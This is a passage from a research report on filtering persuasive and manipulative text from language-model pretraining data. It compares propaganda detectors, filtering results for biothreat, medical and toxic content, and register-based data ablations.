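The scores clearly drop as the task becomes more precise, although they come from different datasets and slightly different versions of F1. The highest score, 98 per cent, probably overstates how well the detector works. Of the 485 propaganda articles that Jose and colleagues used, 350 came from one collection, while 346 of the 359 other articles came from another, so the detector may have partly learned to tell the two collections apart. Its close agreement with human annotators on 200 articles written by Llama 3.1 counts against this explanation. But the researchers had told Llama to write either extreme propaganda or neutral news, and most web pages are neither.

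The score of 73.5 per cent is the average of the F1 for sentences that contain a technique and the F1 for sentences that don't. A program that gave every sentence the more common label would score 41.9 per cent. Without special training, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and 67.3 per cent, less than the much smaller model that Kmainasi and colleagues trained for the task, so a more capable general model is not necessarily a better filter.

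Detectors also do worse on text unlike their training examples. Kmainasi and colleagues added articles to an earlier set of English news. A detector trained only to identify whether a technique was present then did much better on the new test, but its score on the original test fell from 64.1 to 59.3 per cent. Training on several tasks and both languages at once raised the score on the original test to 68.5 per cent. Meguellati and colleagues had to retrain their news detector on labelled Facebook advertisements before using it to study an Australian election. A web corpus contains far more kinds of text than news and election advertising.

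The labels themselves are uncertain. Kmainasi and colleagues compared the phrases each English annotator had marked with the final labels and found agreement of 0.535, where 1 is perfect. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) reports an F1 of 63 per cent between annotators of Indian news, although the researchers had deliberately included hard cases. Discussion considerably raised agreement among the annotators who checked the QProp articles, from about 0.6, where 0 is chance, to about 0.85. A developer who labels training data for a filter could do the same, but the filter would then detect whatever that group had agreed to label.

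Ordinary journalism uses the same techniques as propaganda, so even a perfect detector of those techniques would flag both. In ProBel, 28 per cent of the English examples, which are mostly news sentences, contain at least one technique. The English training articles in the test that Meguellati and colleagues used contain an average of 16 marked uses of techniques. A developer who discarded every article containing a technique would probably remove much of the news in the corpus.

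Jose and colleagues list several mistakes their detector made. It flagged a sentence as name-calling because it reported that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless". It treated a prayer for the writer's state after an earthquake as flag-waving, and the word "languishing" in a report on sugar prices as loaded language. It also had trouble distinguishing an appeal to fear from factual reporting about when the next big earthquake might come. They had to leave out repetition, a technique that works across several sentences, because the detector processes one sentence at a time.

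Kmainasi and colleagues warn that people could use such detectors to suppress legitimate criticism and satire, and recommend using them only to support trained human reviewers. Nobody can review every page of a pretraining corpus, so a filter would have to remove text based on the detector's output alone.

The computing power needed for detection is another obstacle. The detector in ProBel has 7 billion parameters, and running it over a corpus would take about a third of the computing power needed to train a model of the same size on that corpus. Meguellati and colleagues' detector has only 110 million parameters and would take about one-sixtieth as much computing power as ProBel's.

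### Single tokens

A filter can also flag individual tokens. One way to use it is to keep the flagged tokens in the document but leave them out of the loss, so that the model has them as context but does not learn to produce them. In the article on knife sharpening, the loss would then include the instructions but not the pitch for the whetstone.

This requires a detector that finds where the pitch begins and ends. The scores of 24 to 30 per cent for phrases are the closest available evidence of how well this works, although a block of sales copy should be easier to mark than a manipulative phrase in a news story. Precise boundaries also matter less if the developer accepts losing a sentence on either side.

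A more basic problem is that single words are rarely persuasive. The word "free" may appear in a sales slogan or in a sentence about sugar-free gum. A filter that skipped only the emotional words in an advertisement would still let the model learn how the copywriter ordered the appeal. A well-made argument may run for ten paragraphs without a word that looks persuasive, so a token filter would either miss it or have to remove all of it. Rathi and Radford tested token filtering on medicine, which is an easier target because many medical terms identify the subject by themselves.

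### From error rates to lost text

How much harm a detector's mistakes do depends on how common the targeted text is. If a share $s$ of the corpus is targeted, the filter has recall $R$, and it wrongly removes a share $f$ of all other text (the false-positive rate), its precision is

$$P=\frac{Rs}{Rs+f(1-s)}$$

This example assumes a corpus of 1,000 billion tokens. The broad filter targets all persuasive text, assumed to be 15 per cent of the corpus, which matches the share that Myntti and colleagues' counts give for Informational Persuasion. Its assumed recall is 90 per cent and its assumed false-positive rate is 5 per cent. The narrow filter targets only manipulative text, assumed to be 0.5 per cent of the corpus, with an assumed recall of 80 per cent and false-positive rate of 2 per cent. The last column shows a broad filter whose precision and recall are both 77 per cent, which matches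 the average F1 that Burchell and colleagues give for the register classifier.

| Billions of tokens | Broad filter | Narrow filter | Broad filter at 77% F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted text in the corpus | 150 | 5 | 150 |
| Targeted text removed | 135 | 4 | 115.5 |
| Other text removed | 42.5 | 19.9 | 34.5 |
| Total removed | 177.5 | 23.9 | 150 |
| Targeted text left | 15 | 1 | 34.5 |
| Precision | 76% | 17% | 77% |

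The first broad filter has an F1 of about 82 per cent, slightly better than today's register classifiers, but still leaves 15 billion persuasive tokens. With an F1 of 77 per cent, it leaves more than twice as many. Both figures are optimistic because they assume a page's register correctly shows whether it is persuasive.

The narrow filter wrongly removes five tokens for every one it should remove. Its false-positive rate is lower than the broad filter's, but there is far more text on which it can make mistakes. To match the broad filter's precision of 76 per cent, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.13 per cent. In a collection of news sentences like ProBel's, where 28 per cent contain a technique, a detector with the narrow filter's recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of 94 per cent. Precision measured on such a collection can therefore be a very misleading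 guide to how the filter will perform on a web corpus.

A developer might accept the narrow filter whatever its precision, because it removes only 2.4 per cent of the corpus. But its mistakes will probably be concentrated in text that looks manipulative, such as health warnings, campaigning journalism and courtroom speeches. The filter would also do little about persuasion in general. If the corpus contains 150 billion persuasive tokens, including the manipulative ones, at least 126 billion would remain, because the filter removes only 24 billion tokens in total.

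Anyone assessing a filter should ask for error rates measured on the corpus itself. To estimate precision, people can label a random sample of the removed documents. Estimating recall takes more work because they also have to find what the filter missed among the documents it kept. After the broad filter, about 18 in every 1,000 remaining documents would be persuasive if all documents were equally long. A sample of 1,000 would put the leftover persuasive text between about 9 and 23 billion tokens. After the narrow filter, a sample of the same size would contain about one manipulative document, so a useful estimate would require tens of thousands of labelled documents.

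### Would it be enough to remove only manipulative text?

Removing only manipulative text would spare honest advocacy, but it requires a classifier that can distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Meguellati and colleagues define persuasion as influencing people "while ostensibly respecting individual autonomy", but a good manipulator also appears to respect the reader's autonomy. To tell the difference, people usually need to know whether the claims are true, what the writer intended and whether the reader had a fair chance to judge, and a web page often gives little sign of any of this.

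Intentions are especially hard to label. In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026), annotators sorted propaganda tweets by what the writer was trying to achieve. Their agreement was 0.309, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.594 for an earlier set of categories that was easier to apply. Often the guidelines were clear enough, but several intentions were plausible for the same tweet.

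Style is a poor guide to which text to remove. A leaflet might warn parents that measles can kill an unvaccinated child and urge them to book an appointment this week. A detector of persuasion techniques would probably flag its fear and urgency, yet the warning is true and parents have good reason to hear it. A leaflet that calmly lists invented vaccine ingredients would probably pass. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) recommends adding fact-checking to separate persuasive rhetoric from disinformation. That would help with both leaflets, but checking the facts in billions of documents is much more work than classifying their style.

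A legal brief is one-sided by design. The lawyer cites the helpful precedents, plays down the others and questions the reliability of a witness, which is classed as "doubt" on the lists of persuasion techniques. None of this manipulates a judge, who knows whom the lawyer represents and will also hear the other side. The same pages could mislead a newspaper reader who took them for a neutral account of the case. Whether the text is manipulative depends on where it appears and who reads it, and a scraped copy may not include that information.

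Whether to remove a history book that quotes propaganda, or only the quotations, depends on the filter's purpose. The book is informative, so a filter for manipulative documents should keep it. A filter for manipulative passages would probably remove the quotations and leave the historian's commentary without the text it discusses. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* describes the same difficulty with posts that discuss a propaganda narrative critically and share much of its language. But removing the quotations isn't a mistake if the aim is to stop a model from learning how propagandists write. Tilde's method excluded history and war as topics, so it would probably have removed a Russian history of the war along with its quotations.

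A filter for manipulative text should keep an essay in which a philosopher argues that we should give far more to charity and asks readers to imagine walking past a drowning child to save their shoes. The example is meant to disturb, and the essay may well change what readers do with their money, but the philosopher states every premise openly, and readers can reject any of them.

A model could learn a great deal about persuasion from honest arguments, such as briefs and essays, because they show how to choose evidence. That approach worked well in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A filter that removed only manipulative text might make a model less inclined to use scare tactics, but a developer who wanted to reduce its persuasive skill would probably have to remove the honest arguments too.

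## What filtering has achieved for other content, and whether persuasion is alike

Filters for specialist knowledge, such as medicine or biology relevant to weapons, have worked well in some tests. Filters for toxic text made models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. Persuasion looks more like toxicity than like medicine, so a filter for persuasive text would probably work less well than one for medicine.

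### Knowledge about weapons

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They began with a blocklist of terms that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. About 92 per cent of documents in the corpus contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others. In the last stage of training, the milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents and restored nearly half of them. Every model, filtered or not, trained on 550 billion tokens, so the amount of training data can't explain differences in the results.

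The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about topics such as virology. A model can score well on such tests without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense.

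O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers don't consider 300 million tokens a very large amount, and they expect that an attacker would mainly struggle to find good expert text. Someone who wanted advertisements and speeches would have little trouble finding them.

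The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. They answered well when it included a scientific abstract that contained the answer.

Anthropic's result was more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing would score 25 per cent, the filter removed a third of the accuracy above chance:

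$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

The unfiltered model had so little harmful knowledge that there was not much to remove. Filtering at the chosen threshold did not significantly lower scores for prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. The team did not test whether further training would restore the harmful knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do very well in testing but filter poorly. Their best classifier, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.96 on test documents. But when they ran it after a smaller classifier, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages.

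### Removing medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford got the most dramatic results when they tried to remove medical ability from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving ability in related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for really dangerous abilities, which models this small are too weak to show. Their best method filtered individual tokens and left the rest of each document in place.

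To do this they needed labelled examples of medical tokens, which nobody had made. They took an existing sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally responding to one recognisable kind of text. Other language models described the features and picked out those related to medicine, and the researchers kept 600. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that drew a weaker response, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

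Labelling a whole corpus this way would take far too much computing power, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a small classifier. It reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computing. Its F1 on web text was 0.89. The classifier then scored every token in the corpus, and the researchers marked those above a threshold as medical.

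In the milder form of the filter, called loss masking, training ignores the marked tokens when it calculates the loss:

$$L=-\sum_{t} m_t\,\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the sentence "The ferry was late, so the doctor inserted the catheter at the harbour," the model learns to predict the words about the ferry and the harbour but not "inserted the catheter". Those three words are still in its input when it predicts "at the harbour", so it may learn something about them. In the stricter form, called removal, the researchers also replace the medical words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

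They measured success by how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest models, this was about one seven-thousandth of the power used to train the filtered model when they removed tokens, and about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. They call these slowdowns of 7,000 and 30 times.

The computing power used to train their models grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. So on medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal performed about as well as an ordinary model with 20 million parameters ($1.8\text{ billion}/\sqrt{7000}$). With document filtering, the equivalent would be about 330 million. But the smallest model they trained had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend well beyond the models they tested, which makes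 it better evidence of a very large effect than of that exact number.

The filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but they matched the unfiltered model in other subjects. Token filtering sharply reduced the quality of the answers the models wrote in their own words to health questions. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in correctness in one part of the paper and a drop of up to twentyfold in another.

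Document filtering, which most proposals for persuasive text would amount to, was much weaker than token removal and gave less protection against retraining. Restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

### How label errors weaken a filter

Rathi and Radford also tested what happens when the classifier makes more mistakes. They flipped some of its labels at random, turning medical tokens into non-medical ones and the reverse. If the classifier has accuracy $a$ and a share $r$ of its labels are flipped, the error rate is

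$$e = 1-a(1-r)-r(1-a)$$

The original classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so flipping one label in twenty raises its error rate from 11 per cent to about 15 per cent. The first few added errors weakened the filter the most. Persuasion detectors probably already make enough mistakes to lose much of the benefit of filtering.

A developer whose filter misses unwanted text can lower the threshold until it catches nearly all of it, along with a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn everything else from what remains. This is reasonable for medical text, which makes up a limited part of the web. Persuasive text is much more common, so the same approach would remove a far larger share of the corpus.

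More encouragingly, they also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving each token the label of the text around it. These classifiers were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, and the resulting filters still worked. Researchers could train a token classifier for advertising the same way, using web pages already labelled by register. It might learn which part of an article about sharpening knives is the pitch for a whetstone without being shown where the pitch is, though advertising has fewer telltale words than medicine.

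Even an error-free classifier might not remove the right text. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge, which they use as a stand-in for the real target, tokens that improve medical ability. They concede that some influential text may contain no medical knowledge. In medicine the two overlap heavily, because a model must be trained on text about which drug treats which disease before it can state those facts. A classifier for persuasive text would likewise find text that persuades, when the target is text that improves a model's ability to persuade. The overlap is probably much smaller here, since a careful court judgment may improve that ability more than a bad advertisement does.

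### What happened with toxic text

Results for toxic text (insulting, threatening or obscene text) are less encouraging. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, a large corpus of English web pages. They scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with a widely available classifier and removed every document above a threshold. The table shows the models' percentage changes relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

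| Documents removed | Share of corpus kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |

The strictest version of the filter halved the models' production of toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity, even after training on labelled examples. The model best at recognition had been pretrained on data with the least toxic documents removed. Longpre and colleagues caution that the decline in question answering may reflect the smaller corpus. They did not train a model on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random, which could have settled this.

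They also found that filtering for one property can change another in an unexpected direction. A filter that favoured text resembling Wikipedia and books made models produce more toxic text. In the corpora they studied, books contain some of the best-written text and some of the most profane. A developer who filters out advertisements should therefore measure the effect on the model's persuasiveness rather than infer it from the kind of text removed.

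Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text the same and raised the share of 4chan posts to as much as a quarter of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and rated the output from 0 to 100.

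| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity with clean data only | Toxicity with 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means finding a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the model away from it as it generates text. The model trained on 4chan was more toxic before treatment but less toxic after every treatment, although the difference was small for two of them. When more than 10 per cent of the data was toxic, steering began to work less well again.

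Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so some concepts must share directions. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its greatest overlap with any other concept,

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of concept $i$. An entanglement of 0 means that the model can change one concept without affecting the others, and an entanglement of 1 means that two concepts lie along the same line. In a toy model, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If persuasion works the same way, a model that has seen few sales pitches may store "persuasive" almost on top of "enthusiastic". Training it not to push products could then also make it sound flat when it congratulates someone.

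These studies mostly measured how often models produced toxic text when given prompts likely to draw it out. They didn't test how hurtful an insult a model could write when asked, which would be the equivalent of testing persuasive skill. If persuasion behaves like toxicity, filtering out persuasive text would make a model less likely to use sales talk unprompted and perhaps worse at warning users about manipulative messages. It would still be unclear how well the model could persuade on request. A developer who mainly wants to stop unrequested persuasion might even do better to keep the persuasive text and correct the model after pretraining.

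### Why the results for medicine and toxicity differ

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a small part of the corpus, but works less well for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require it. They also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. The second *International AI Safety Report* similarly contrasts broad areas of knowledge with narrower behaviours.

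Persuasive skill doesn't fit neatly into either group. Like medicine, it is an ability, but it isn't a set of facts that a model has or hasn't read.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is more useful here because it is more specific. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. A model that has never learned to predict medical words can do this by telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones. This does not work for toxic text, which consists largely of words the model has also seen in harmless contexts, so the model has to recognise an insult from how the words are used.

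Other results support this explanation. Models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary ones. But filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, as expected if both subjects were equally unfamiliar to them. Document filtering worked badly, and the resulting model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

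On this account, persuasive text resembles toxic text. A column urging readers to oppose a bypass uses the same words as a news report on it. A model trained without opinion columns would still know all the words and would have seen most of the arguments in news reports.

### Learning from traces

A filter always misses some of the text it targets, and a model may need very little of that text to learn from it. GPT-2 learned basic French from fragments left in its training data. In one that Rathi and Radford quote, a speaker admits he isn't the cleverest man in the world and then adds "Je ne suis pas un imbecile".

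GPT-2 learned some French from very little text, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on 305 million tokens of biology. This is partly because the two tests set very different standards, and a little clumsy French was enough to count as learning. But the models probably also had to learn different kinds of things. Sentences in a language share many patterns, so each one helps a model learn others. Biological facts are more independent, so reading how one virus spreads doesn't help much with learning which mutation affects another.

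Persuasive writing is full of patterns too. A mattress advertisement and a campaign leaflet can both present a worry, then a remedy, then an instruction to the reader. A model that has learned this order from a few thousand examples could apply it to a product it has never seen advertised. Even a good filter could leave billions of persuasive tokens in a large corpus.

A basic version of the skill might also be nearly as effective as the full one. GPT-2's French was poor, but in the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, models persuaded about as well as people once they wrote clearly, kept to the issue and argued for the side they were assigned. If a short persuasive message needs little more than that, the persuasive text that a filter misses may be enough to teach it.

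### Four tests for persuasive text

Filtering is most likely to remove an ability if the relevant text has its own vocabulary, appears in only a few documents and teaches something the model can't learn elsewhere. Researchers also need a clear measure of the ability to tell whether the filter worked.

| Test | Medicine and biological threats | Toxic text | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive vocabulary | Yes | Partly | For some advertising |
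| Concentrated in few documents | Mostly | No | No |
| No substitutes elsewhere | Largely | No | No |
| Clear measure of success | Yes | Partly | Yes, but expensive |

*Deep Ignorance* could start with a simple word search, which cleared more than nine documents in ten, because the content it targeted has a distinctive vocabulary. A similar list for persuasion might include "order now" and "limited offer". It would catch shop pages, many of which ordinary quality filters already remove, but miss a reasoned essay in favour of a wealth tax. Adding words such as "should" and "must" would catch the essay, but also safety manuals and recipes.

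Persuasive text is also spread more widely than the biology text. The strict biology filter, deliberately set to remove too much, removed 8.4 per cent of documents. The three registers closest to persuasion make up about 30 per cent of English web text in the HPLT corpus, and persuasion also appears in other registers. A network of propaganda websites is easier to isolate, but blocking it would mostly keep a model from learning that network's particular stories.

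The effect of filtering depends most on whether other text can teach the same ability. General competence didn't make up for the facts that the medical models lost, and some of their answers were fluent but wrong. When asked about dry lips, one filtered model answered coherently that they can be a symptom of cancer, among other conditions. That answer is poor medical information, but it could still frighten a reader into buying lip balm. In persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims have worked about as well as accurate ones, so a persuader can rely on plausible inventions in a way that a doctor can't.

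Even in biology, substitute text sometimes helped the model. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false information about biological threats, hoping to confuse the model further, but training on them often raised its score on the harmful questions. They suspect that text resembling biology was enough to help it guess. Similarly, a developer who replaced real advertisements with deliberately weak ones might still teach the model how advertisements are written.

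Testing whether a filter has made a model less persuasive is possible but slow. An exam has correct answers and a known score for guessing, and a computer can mark it in minutes, but a persuasion test needs thousands of readers. Loss on persuasive text is quicker to measure, but a model that has never learned to predict advertisements will predict them badly whether or not it can still change minds. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical text, but they warn that loss masking acts directly on this measure, so they added exams and open questions. A claim that a filter "slowed the learning of persuasion 100-fold" would mean little if it rested only on the loss on persuasive text.

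### How large an effect to expect

The medical results allow a rough calculation of how much a persuasion filter might achieve under favourable conditions. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.59 points to a model's persuasive effect. If a filter set persuasion back by a factor $S$ in computing power, the expected loss would be

$$\Delta=1.59\,\log_{10}S$$

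With the 30-fold slowdown from document filtering, this gives about 2.3 points. A 7,000-fold slowdown gives about 6.1 points, compared with the 8.3 points that models in those experiments achieved when told only to be persuasive.

Both estimates are probably much too high. Cutting computing power makes a model worse at everything, including grammar and general knowledge, and much of the 1.59 points may come from those broader losses, which a filter that worked as intended would not cause. Persuasive text also poorly meets the criteria that made medicine a good target, so a document filter might not achieve even a 30-fold slowdown. A loss of less than 2 points seems more likely than one of 6, although no experiment has measured either.

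Researchers could run a small test with the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released, which are large enough to write a persuasive message after light instruction tuning. They could ask both models to argue for and against tighter rules on virus research, and then for and against a tax on sugar. If the filtered model were less persuasive than the unfiltered one only on virus research, the likely reason would be the facts missing from its training. That would suggest that filtering can reduce persuasion on a subject by removing knowledge of it, but losing that knowledge would be a serious drawback for most political subjects.

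## What filtering persuasive text would cost in general writing

On the benchmarks researchers have used so far, removing sales copy from a pretraining corpus seems to hurt performance little, and removing opinion writing seems to hurt it more. But those benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that leaves either kind of text out of pretraining and then scores the model's prose. Any estimate of the harm to general writing also has to separate unintended damage from the intended loss of persuasive skill, because some everyday writing, such as a cover letter or a grant proposal, is meant to persuade.

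### Models trained on one kind of text

Myntti and colleagues trained 19 models with 1.71 billion parameters, each on about 100 billion tokens. They trained twelve of these on a single kind of text each from the HPLT v2 corpus, either one of the nine registers, one of two subregisters, or the pages labelled both How-to and Informational Description. They tested every model on nine benchmarks. Some contain exam questions, one tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, and others test everyday knowledge of objects and social situations. Guessing would score about 31 per cent on average.

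| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pages with both How-to and Informational Description labels | 46.5% |
| All of HPLT v2, for comparison | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person (subregister) | 45.2% |
| **Opinion** | 44.7% |
| How-to | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational Description | 43.7% |
| Interactive Discussion | 43.1% |
| **Spoken** | 42.2% |
| News (subregister) | 41.8% |
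| **Informational Persuasion** | 39.3% |
| Machine Translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

The model trained on Informational Persuasion, which is mostly advertisements and commercial sites, beat only the models trained on machine translation and on lyrics. Overall, it scored about 8 points above guessing, compared with 15 for the model trained on the whole corpus. It did badly on all nine benchmarks, and worse than guessing on the harder of two sets of science questions.

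Opinion text did surprisingly well. Myntti and colleagues rank it fourth, although it is level with How-to in the scores in their appendix. It was especially useful for resolving pronouns and answering questions about social situations and everyday knowledge.

These positions also hold on an alternative average in the appendix, which counts each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, one of the nine benchmarks, as a separate test. On that average, Opinion ranks second among the nine registers and Informational Persuasion ranks second from last.

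The researchers then mixed the more successful kinds of text in equal parts, adding one kind at a time.

| Mixture | Share of each part | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| How-to, descriptions, and pages with both How-to and Informational Description labels | 33% | 46.6% |
| The same plus Opinion | 25% | 47.5% |
| The same plus Narrative | 20% | 47.2% |
| The same plus Interactive Discussion | 17% | 46.4% |
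| The same plus Spoken | 14% | 46.5% |
| FineWeb, for comparison | | 46.6% |

Adding Opinion raised the score by 0.9 points, the largest gain in the series. The models trained on the two best mixtures, neither of which contains Informational Persuasion, outscored the model trained on FineWeb. These results suggest, but don't establish, that a developer can discard advertisements and should keep opinion columns.

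### Why these scores do not give the price of a filter

Myntti and colleagues made their five mixtures from kinds of text that had scored well alone, so none of the mixtures, including the best ones, contained Informational Persuasion. Nobody has therefore seen how a moderate amount of sales copy would affect a good mixture.

A register's score alone is also a poor guide to what a corpus would lose without it. The model trained on all of HPLT v2 scored 45.7 per cent, higher than any model trained on just one of the nine registers. If registers contributed independently, it should have scored about 42.5, the average of the nine single-register scores weighted by each register's share of the tokens. Registers evidently supply things that the others lack, and commercial pages may do so too. For example, a hardware shop's catalogue lists hundreds of tools and their uses, which few encyclopedias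 do.

The gain from adding Opinion is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the 25 billion tokens of Opinion replaced as many tokens of instructions and descriptions. The score may have risen partly because the earlier mixture contained too much of that text. When the researchers added forum text, the score fell by 0.9 points, but Opinion's share also fell, from 20 to 17 per cent.

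Filtering looks better when compared with unfiltered text. The mixture without any Opinion, Spoken or Informational Persuasion text matched FineWeb and beat the full HPLT v2 corpus by 0.8 points. On these benchmarks, a developer who removed all three registers might fall short of the best achievable score but would not necessarily score lower than with an ordinary corpus. The mixture also lacked news, forums and machine translation, so its advantage over HPLT v2 may have little to do with removing persuasive text.

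Differences of less than a point are uncertain. Myntti and colleagues trained one model on each dataset, so their results don't show how much the score would vary between two runs on the same data. If each benchmark had 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone would give a nine-benchmark average a standard error of about half a point. The 0.9-point gain from Opinion could be partly luck, but the gap of more than 5 points between Opinion and Informational Persuasion is far too large to be luck.

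Pages labeled as both instructions and information produced a better model than either register separately, and a better one than the whole corpus. Pages that combine information with selling, such as a vineyard's history with an order form, might also be more useful for training than either register alone, but no one has trained a model on them. A filter that removes every page with the persuasion label would remove all of these pages.

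The low score for Informational Persuasion may reflect bad writing more than selling. The researchers' version of HPLT v2 still contained low-quality pages, and ordinary quality filters remove most sales copy anyway. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small language models that label each document for 18 properties, including commercial bias, writing quality and content type. Researchers could use these labels to separate the two explanations by comparing a well-written page that sells tents with an equally well-written page about tents that sells nothing.

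Idahl and colleagues have published labels for over three billion documents, so a researcher could start without running the tool. The labels come from a model trained to imitate larger models. Its overall agreement with Gemini 3 Pro is 0.78, where 1 is perfect, but this is little evidence of how well it agrees with people.

### Other ablations by kind of text

Wettig and colleagues came closer to testing what a filter would do, because they varied the share of every format at once. They trained 512 very small models on random mixtures of their 24 formats. They then fitted a statistical model that uses each format's share to predict performance on MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage). They used that model to calculate the mixture that should do best on both benchmarks.

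| Format | Share in the corpus | Share in the calculated mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | 5.3% |
| Spam or advertising | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Organisational news, including press releases | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Nonfiction writing, including editorials | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Audio transcript, including speeches | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.9% |
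| Tutorial | 3.6% | 20.3% |

A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on this mixture averaged 53.4 per cent on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original proportions. This supports the view that most advertising is dispensable. Product pages kept almost half their share, possibly because the calculation included a small penalty for departing from the original corpus.

The result for reviews seems to conflict with Myntti and colleagues' finding that Opinion, a register that includes reviews, is useful. Blogs may be the useful part of Opinion. When Wettig and colleagues calculated a separate mixture for each benchmark, both mixtures contained more personal blogs than the corpus. The results may also differ because Opinion helped most on a benchmark of everyday knowledge that Wettig and colleagues did not optimise for.

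The language and the test also matter. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* that adding books and newspapers tended to improve Norwegian models, while fiction seemed to make them worse. In English, however, the News subregister produced one of the worst models.

The cleanest recent design removes one kind of text and keeps everything else fixed. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) used it in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* to study how a small French model learns Québec French. They continued the model's pretraining on 30 million tokens from literature, encyclopedia articles, news, forums and speech. For each variant, they left out one genre, replaced it with text from the others, and trained the model three times.

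The full collection raised the model's score on regional expressions from 27.5 to 33.7 per cent. Without the literary text, the score reached only 28.3, so almost all of the gain was lost. Removing the encyclopedia articles, which had twice as many tokens, did not change the score. A genre's size was therefore a poor guide to its importance. The effect of removing a genre also depended on the test. Leaving out forums and social media barely changed the score on expressions but raised the score from 53 to 65 per cent on judging whether film reviews were positive.

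None of the genres was advertising or opinion, and Khan and colleagues tested only comprehension. But the same design would work for persuasive text. Researchers could train models on a full corpus, one without sales copy, one without opinion writing, one without either, and one with text removed at random. Each of Wettig and colleagues' runs took 183 hours on a single H100 processor, so at that scale three runs on each of the five corpora would take about 2,750 processor hours, which is well within a university group's budget.

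### Benchmarks that leave out prose

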